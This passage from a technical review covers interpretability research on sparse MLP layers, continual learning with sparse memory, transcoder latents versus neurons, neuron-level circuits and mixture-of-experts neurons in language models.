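| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | no limit | 65% |
| Cerebellar MLP | 10 | 71% |
| Fly model | 32 | 82% |
| Cerebellar MLP with EWC | 10 | 86% |
| Network trained on all ten kinds at once | no limit | 93% |

EWC estimates which weights were important for earlier tasks and penalises changes to them, so it needs a signal marking when one task ends and the next begins. The cerebellar MLP and the fly model don't need one. Combining sparse activity with EWC works best, presumably because sparse activity protects whole neurons while EWC protects individual weights in the neurons that two tasks share.

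Sparse activity alone was not enough. In a smaller version with 1,000 neurons, the full design reached 63%, but adding a bias to each output lowered this to 20%. A bias acts like a connection from a cell that is always active, so every new example changes it, and the network ends up predicting the newest classes too often. Biases on the hidden neurons were just as harmful, because they let a few neurons win the competition for almost every input.

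Accuracy also depended heavily on the optimiser. With Adam, a common choice, it dropped to 23%. Adam updates each weight using a running average of past gradients, so it keeps changing a neuron's weights after the neuron has stopped firing, and inactivity no longer protects them as intended. The Sparse Transformer and the weight-sparse models were both trained with a version of Adam, so there is no reason to assume that they would resist forgetting.

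Bricken and colleagues say that every component they took from biology is necessary. This claim is somewhat too strong, because allowing negative weights reduced accuracy only from 63% to 57%.

The fly model, which outperformed the cerebellar MLP, has random, sparse input weights that are fixed, so later tasks can't overwrite them. With 1,000 neurons, the best version of the cerebellar MLP tied with it at 70%, but the fly model gained much more from extra neurons. Bricken and colleagues also removed weights from their own layer after pretraining, hoping to make its neurons overlap less, but it forgot catastrophically. These were only first attempts, but they fit the theory that low fan-in suits random wiring better than learned wiring.

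Both models relied heavily on a separate network, trained earlier on a large set of images, that turned each picture into 256 useful numbers and stayed fixed throughout. When Bricken and colleagues trained such a network together with their layer, many neurons died and the layer could no longer learn continually, because its neurons had adapted to inputs that then changed. This is a serious obstacle for transformers, where training normally changes every layer at once.

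### Updating a language model's memory

One way around this obstacle is to leave most of a language model unchanged and use a memory layer, which holds a large table of slots and reads only a few of them for each token. In this report's terms, a memory layer is a very wide expansion layer with a very low coding level.

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), the model learns new facts by changing only some of these slots. The method ranks slots with TF-IDF, a search-engine formula that gives a high score to words that are common in one document but rare elsewhere. Here, it favours slots that the model uses often for the new facts and rarely for other text. On factual questions, the method balanced learning and forgetting better than changing all the weights or using LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights.

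Even with sparse activity, two unrelated texts may share a few slots. Those are likely to be the ones that almost every text uses, so changing them would do the most damage. The ranking protects these slots, whereas the fly model limits damage by protecting connections to other outputs.

*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to language models that were trained without them. This makes the method more practical, since developers wouldn't have to train a new model from scratch. The models learned new facts quickly and forgot little. Full finetuning taught them less and severely reduced their performance on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

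### From small models to large ones

Small models are useful because researchers can train many of them and change one property at a time. The Sparse Transformer experiments could separate the effect of width from that of sparse activity only because there were 35 models to compare. But all 35 started from the same random seed, so the experiments don't show how much the results would vary by chance.

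It is less clear whether the numbers would hold for a large model. Eight active neurons per layer may be enough for children's stories, in which Korznikov and colleagues found mainly simple concepts about words, characters and plots. A model that also has to handle law, chemistry and computer code might need many more. Qwen3.5-27B has a residual stream of 5,120 numbers and 17,408 neurons in each MLP layer. At the same expansion ratio of 32, each layer would have 163,840 neurons. Sparse activity would save some computation, but the layer would still have to compute every neuron's input to find the eight largest.

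A sparse model may also solve a task differently from a dense one. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) took a trained GPT-2 model and trained it further to use fewer attention connections. On two standard tasks, only about 40 to 50% of the most important attention heads were the same before and after. The aim was to reorganise the model, so this change was expected, but it means that a readable circuit in a sparse model can at best suggest what happens in a dense one.

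Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and connected the two with added layers, called bridges, that translate each model's activity into the other's. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a string with the other mark. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect. Both tests used a dense model with only four layers.

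## What do the neurons of ordinary trained MLP layers represent?

Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that researchers gave up too early on using MLP neurons to explain ordinary language models, at least in the later layers. Sparse models can be trained to have readable neurons, but ordinary models are not trained this way, and the standard view is that their neurons are polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons are hard to use in explanations, so most studies of how a model arrives at an answer use latents instead.

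### Replacing neurons with latents

Since a transcoder approximates an MLP layer, its latents can replace the layer's neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used this substitution in 2024 to look for circuits. In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic extended it to cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can also write to later layers. Their method, circuit tracing, produces a graph for a single prompt. The nodes are active latents, and the links show how strongly each latent contributes to other latents and to the predicted word.

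The case for these graphs depends on latents being better units than neurons, which the early work did not test thoroughly. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) points out that Dunefsky and colleagues did not clearly evaluate how interpretable the original neurons were. Ameisen and colleagues did compare latents with neurons, but they chose the neurons by activity and did not report what happens when the same tracing method runs on neurons.

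### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced circuits through the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B. Their main test used pairs of sentence openings such as "The parents" and "The parent", which call for "are" and "is". Let m be the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one, v a neuron's activation on one opening and v′ its activation on the other. The neuron's score is

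score = (v − v′) × ∂m/∂v

The first factor measures how much the neuron's activity depends on whether the subject is plural, and the second measures how much the preference depends on the neuron. The researchers left the highest-scoring neurons unchanged, set all others to their average activation and checked whether the preference remained.

Two choices made the circuits much smaller. One was to represent an MLP layer by its hidden neurons instead of the numbers it adds to the residual stream, which earlier studies had used. This switch shrank the circuits about a hundredfold, probably because the nonlinearity acts on each hidden neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with single neurons. Nothing similar encourages features to line up with single numbers in the layer's output.

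The other choice was RelP, a better way to calculate the gradient. It treats attention patterns and similar quantities as constants and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two signals. Without the halving, the two factors in a gated neuron would each get full credit for their product.

With both changes, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons restored nearly all of the preference, and switching them off removed nearly all of it. Circuits made of SAE latents were no smaller.

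The researchers also traced how the model answered the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 important neurons, picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the activity of any group except the one for "state" changed the model's top answer. For most of a set of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

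This selection leaves 234 neurons unexplained, and the labels are imprecise. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. A circuit can also be small without its neurons being monosemantic. A neuron may respond to a dozen unrelated things across all kinds of text, but a given prompt usually contains only one of them.

### Neurons on the tests made for SAEs

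Ye and colleagues scored neurons on a standard set of SAE tests. They also tried a TopK version, in which only the ten most active neurons in a layer keep their values. The table shows results for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. The description score measures how well a written description predicts a unit's activity. The last column shows how one of the researchers judged 50 units of each kind without knowing where they came from.

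| Units | Description score | Probing accuracy | Interpretable, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.78 | 0.85 | 15 |
| Transcoder latents | 0.79 | 0.85 | 27 |
| All neurons | 0.71 | 0.83 | 14 |
| Ten most active neurons | 0.77 | 0.77 | 18 |
| Neurons with random weights | 0.68 | 0.80 | not tested |

Thresholding makes neurons about as easy to describe as SAE latents. But the ten most active neurons account for only 16% of the variance in the layer's output, compared with 70% for the SAE, and they do worse at probing than neurons with random weights. Without the threshold, neurons' description scores are only slightly higher than those of neurons with random weights. The researcher also found no clear pattern in 35 of the 50 SAE latents. The results therefore reflect the weakness of the tests and of SAEs as much as the quality of neurons.

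Ye and colleagues also compared the directions that the layer's 9,216 neurons and the transcoder's 16,384 latents write to the residual stream. Only 3.2% of the latents had a cosine above 0.9 with some neuron, and 66% had a cosine below 0.3 with every neuron. The neurons with a close match were easier to interpret. In samples of 50 from each group, the annotator could interpret 23 of the matched neurons and 9 of the unmatched ones.

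### Two directions for each neuron

Counting latents can be misleading because some are active far more often than others. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) therefore measured how much of a transcoder's activity comes from latents that copy neurons.

They first had to decide which input direction a gated neuron responds to, since it has two sets of input weights. Let g and u be its two weighted sums, with weights w_gate and w_up. Its activation is

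a = SiLU(g) × u

or the same with GELU, a similar curve, in Gemma models. When g is large, SiLU(g) is close to g, so

a ≈ gu = ¼(g + u)² − ¼(g − u)²

A strongly positive activation requires a large g + u, which is the input's dot product with w_gate + w_up. A strongly negative one requires a large g − u, which is the dot product with w_gate − w_up. These two directions are perpendicular if w_gate and w_up have the same length. Shabalin and Piotrowski derive the directions from the gradient instead, and their measurements of strongly active neurons in three layers of Gemma 3 4B roughly agree with the prediction.

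They therefore count each neuron as two units, one for each sign of its activation, which write to the residual stream in opposite directions. A strongly active gated neuron split this way is much closer to a simple threshold unit than you would expect from its equation, but the approximation fails when g is small.

Most neurons have activations close to zero most of the time, so the researchers kept only the strongest 32 to 128 per layer. Keeping 64 of the 10,240 neurons in a layer of Gemma 3 4B gives a coding level of 0.6%. The layer then works like a narrow transcoder that needed no additional training.

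On its own, this thresholded layer replaces the original poorly, with a reconstruction error larger than the variance of the output. Adding a trained linear map after it largely restores the model's predictions and keeps them closer to the original model's than transcoders do, although transcoders still reconstruct the layer's output better. The comparison probably favours the neurons, because the researchers trained their linear map partly on the model's predictions and describe no such tuning for the transcoders.

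### Latents that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski call a latent a neuron feature if its input and output directions both closely match those of the same neuron. They usually require a cosine above 0.6 or 0.7. By a simple estimate, the best match among 20,480 random directions in Gemma 3 4B's residual stream would have a cosine of about 0.08, so matches this close are not accidental.

They examined 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. With a threshold of 0.7, neuron features made up 14% to 59% of the active latents in the later half of each model, and about half or more in eight of the 13. In the earlier half, they made up 10% to 46%. Neuron features are a much smaller part of the dictionary, 4% to 31% in the later half, but each is typically active far more often than other latents.

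It makes sense that a transcoder would copy neurons, because the layer's output is a sum of one direction per neuron, each multiplied by that neuron's activation. Copying the most active neurons is therefore a good way to predict the output. Similarly, in the sparse model with known neurons, the transcoder recovered those neurons better than the SAE did.

A feature that copies a neuron usually covers only part of what the neuron does. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical feature of this kind was active about a third as often as its neuron ranked among the strongest. The feature can also be ambiguous in the same way as its neuron. One neuron in that layer responds to "red" but also to "transparent" and "display", and its copy in a published transcoder responds to both "red" and "transparent".

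Some neurons represent continuous variables. Gemma 3 4B can track its position in a line of text, which helps it predict where the line will break. Of the eight transcoder latents in layer 20 most clearly tuned to a particular position, seven had a matching neuron tuned to about the same position. So at least some of the tiling seen in dictionaries is already present in the neurons. In the next layer, two latents were near-copies of the same neuron, with slightly shifted peaks, which looks like feature splitting.

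### Which latents come back after retraining?

Shabalin and Piotrowski also retrained transcoders from a different random start. The table shows how many latents had a close match in the second run, for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B.

| Type of transcoder | Latents | Latents that recur | Neuron features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | about 33,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 |
| TopK | about 262,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 |
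| TopK | about 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 |
| JumpReLU | about 262,000 | 67,000 | 13,000 |

In the smallest TopK transcoder, 78% of the recurring latents are neuron features. Making the dictionary about 30 times larger only doubles the number of recurring latents, to roughly twice the number of neurons. This suggests that larger dictionaries may not keep finding reliable new units.

The JumpReLU transcoder is very different, with at least 54,000 recurring latents that are not neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski leave open what these latents are, so their conclusion that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the MLP layer is too strong.

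The TopK result also depends on how the latents are initialized, so the number of neuron features partly reflects the training method. Latents that did not copy a neuron kept a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting directions, which makes close matches between runs unlikely. Starting the latents from neuron directions instead raised the share whose input direction resembled a neuron's from 11% to 92%, with little change in reconstruction.

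A network can evidently approximate an MLP layer's computation without using the same neurons, and even a perfect imitation might not reproduce them all. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained new gated MLP layers to imitate one from Gemma 3 4B. A layer of the same width recovered 73% of the original neurons. A layer a quarter as wide recovered only 6%, although it still explained most of the variance in the original's output.

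### Do the copies do the work?

The researchers also compared each transcoder's local behaviour with that of the MLP layer. A layer's Jacobian is a matrix that lists how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For a transcoder it is

J = Σ d e^T

where the sum runs over the active latents, and e and d are a latent's input and output directions. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine of about 0.3 with the real one. The neuron features alone reached the same value, and all the other latents together reached only about 0.05.

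However, the test favours latents that copy single neurons over latents that summarise many. The MLP layer's Jacobian is a sum of one term per neuron, so a latent that copies an active neuron will match part of it almost automatically. The test also covers only very small changes to the input.

Removing latents is a more direct test. Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer. In a published transcoder for that layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 latents that write to the same small part of the output, and 63 of them closely match a neuron's output direction. Removing all 87 lowered the model's addition accuracy from 94% to 31%.

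Removing only the 63 lowered it to 75%, while removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. The researchers regard these 24 as artefacts of incomplete training. But the drop from 75% to 31% when both groups were removed suggests that the 24 matter once the 63 are gone, perhaps because the two groups are partly redundant.

### What single neurons miss

The evidence for readable neurons comes mostly from their strongest activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten text excerpts for each of two units and asked it which unit an eleventh excerpt belonged to. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder latents when the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range. A neuron can therefore look monosemantic on the examples researchers usually inspect and still be polysemantic.

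A model can use such a neuron in combination with others. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three ambiguous neurons become active in layer 22: the neuron for "red", "transparent" and "display", one that responds to colours in general, and one that responds to words that look or sound like "red", such as "Ted". None of them responds only to "red", but "red" is the obvious word that fits all three.

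One of the researchers' own transcoders had latents for "red" alone. The output direction of one such latent was roughly 0.68 times the first neuron's plus 0.38 times the colour neuron's, with smaller contributions from two other neurons. Together, the four neurons matched it with a cosine of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone. Here the transcoder seems to have added something useful, a single latent for a combination that the model expresses with several neurons.

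Pairs of words are a harder case for neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common pairs, such as "social security" and "public health", in the first six layers of two dense models. For each pair, they chose the unit that best separated texts containing the pair from texts containing only one of its words. They then checked whether the text that most strongly activated this unit contained the pair.

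| Model | Units | Top text contains the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | neurons | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | published transcoder | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | neurons | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | TopK transcoder | 2.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Matryoshka transcoder | 21.7% |

A unit for "social security" would respond to a conjunction, like a granule cell in Marr's theory. An ordinary MLP layer has few neurons to spare for such units. The researchers' text sample contained more than 11,000 suitable pairs that each occurred at least 3,000 times, while a layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons for everything it does.

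A probe on the eight most useful neurons could still distinguish texts with the pair from texts without it about 98 to 99% of the time. The early layers therefore seem to represent word pairs with combinations of neurons. The Qwen results also show that a transcoder won't necessarily find a unit for each pair, since the two transcoders differed mainly in their training objective.

### Mixture-of-experts models

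Many recent language models replace the single MLP layer in each block with a mixture of experts, which consists of many small MLPs and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. The layer is much wider as a result, but most of it is inactive for any given token, so it is close to a natural test of expansion.

In Gemma 4 26B A4B, for example, each layer has 128 routed experts with 704 neurons each and a shared expert with 2,112 neurons that is always in use, according to the dimensions that Shabalin and Piotrowski list. The layer therefore has 92,224 neurons for a residual stream of 2,816 numbers, an expansion ratio of about 33, close to the rat's. Only eight routed experts and the shared expert are used for each token, so at most 8.4% of the neurons can be active at once.

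In the word-pair test, the neurons of the routed experts matched 20.1% of the pairs. The model's other neurons, presumably those of the shared expert, matched only 0.9%. The routed experts' neurons matched far more pairs than either dense model's neurons, about as many as the better Qwen transcoder, and far fewer than the Gemma transcoder. The dense and mixture models differ in size and training as well as in width, so the comparison can't show that expansion alone caused the improvement.

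Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared dense and mixture models more broadly, using 12 models and 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of code. A single neuron from an expert usually identified a concept better than one from a dense model. The advantage was larger in models that use a smaller fraction of their experts for each token. OLMoE-1B-7B also did better than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses about seven times as many parameters per token. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found the same tendency in toy models with artificial data.

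The probing method favours the experts in two ways. Each probe uses only tokens that the router sent to that expert, so the router has already partly sorted them. The researchers also report the best result from any expert in any layer, which gives a model with many experts more chances of a high score. Some experts may receive few test tokens, which makes high scores by chance more likely.

Korznikov and colleagues, in their paper on the Sparse Transformer, still describe the units in these models as polysemantic, citing *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2025). But Guo and colleagues studied whole experts rather than individual units. Developers usually train the router to spread tokens evenly so that no expert goes unused. Guo and colleagues argue that this sends similar tokens to different experts and makes the experts more alike. Adding two training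 objectives reduced the overlap between experts by up to 45%.

The paper is weak evidence about single neurons, because overlapping experts might well have polysemantic neurons but could also share monosemantic ones.

Shabalin and Piotrowski's circuits for Gemma 4 provide stronger evidence for polysemanticity. In the 23 short prompts they traced, one or two experts usually had most of the influence among a layer's routed experts. In most layers, however, the shared expert had more influence than all the routed experts together, although it contains only 2.3% of the neurons. The shared expert's neurons looked largely polysemantic in the few circuits they inspected in two similar Qwen models. So even if the routed neurons are specific, much of the computation may pass through a small, dense layer.

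Herbst and colleagues suggest describing whole experts instead of neurons. They found that experts tend to specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, rather than in broad subjects like biology. Describing experts makes a model easier to survey, but it can't show what each of an expert's hundreds of neurons contributes.

### Are complete dictionaries necessary?

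Mixture-of-experts models also make it harder to build a complete dictionary. Each layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder with 262,144 latents on one of these layers, almost enough to give every neuron one latent for its positive activations and another for its negative ones, but it copied only about a quarter of the neurons. They advise against transcoders less than four times as wide as the layer. Following that advice in all 40 layers would take about 21 million latents.

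Some safety work may not need a complete dictionary. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes how his team came to favour testable tasks related to safety problems in current models.

This approach makes complete dictionaries less urgent but does not show that they are impossible. A monitor for deception, for example, needs a reliable signal of deception and can ignore most of what the model represents. That signal could come from a latent, a probe or a few neurons. Neurons are practical because they come with the model and leave no reconstruction error, and Arora and colleagues recommend comparing every new dictionary method with them.
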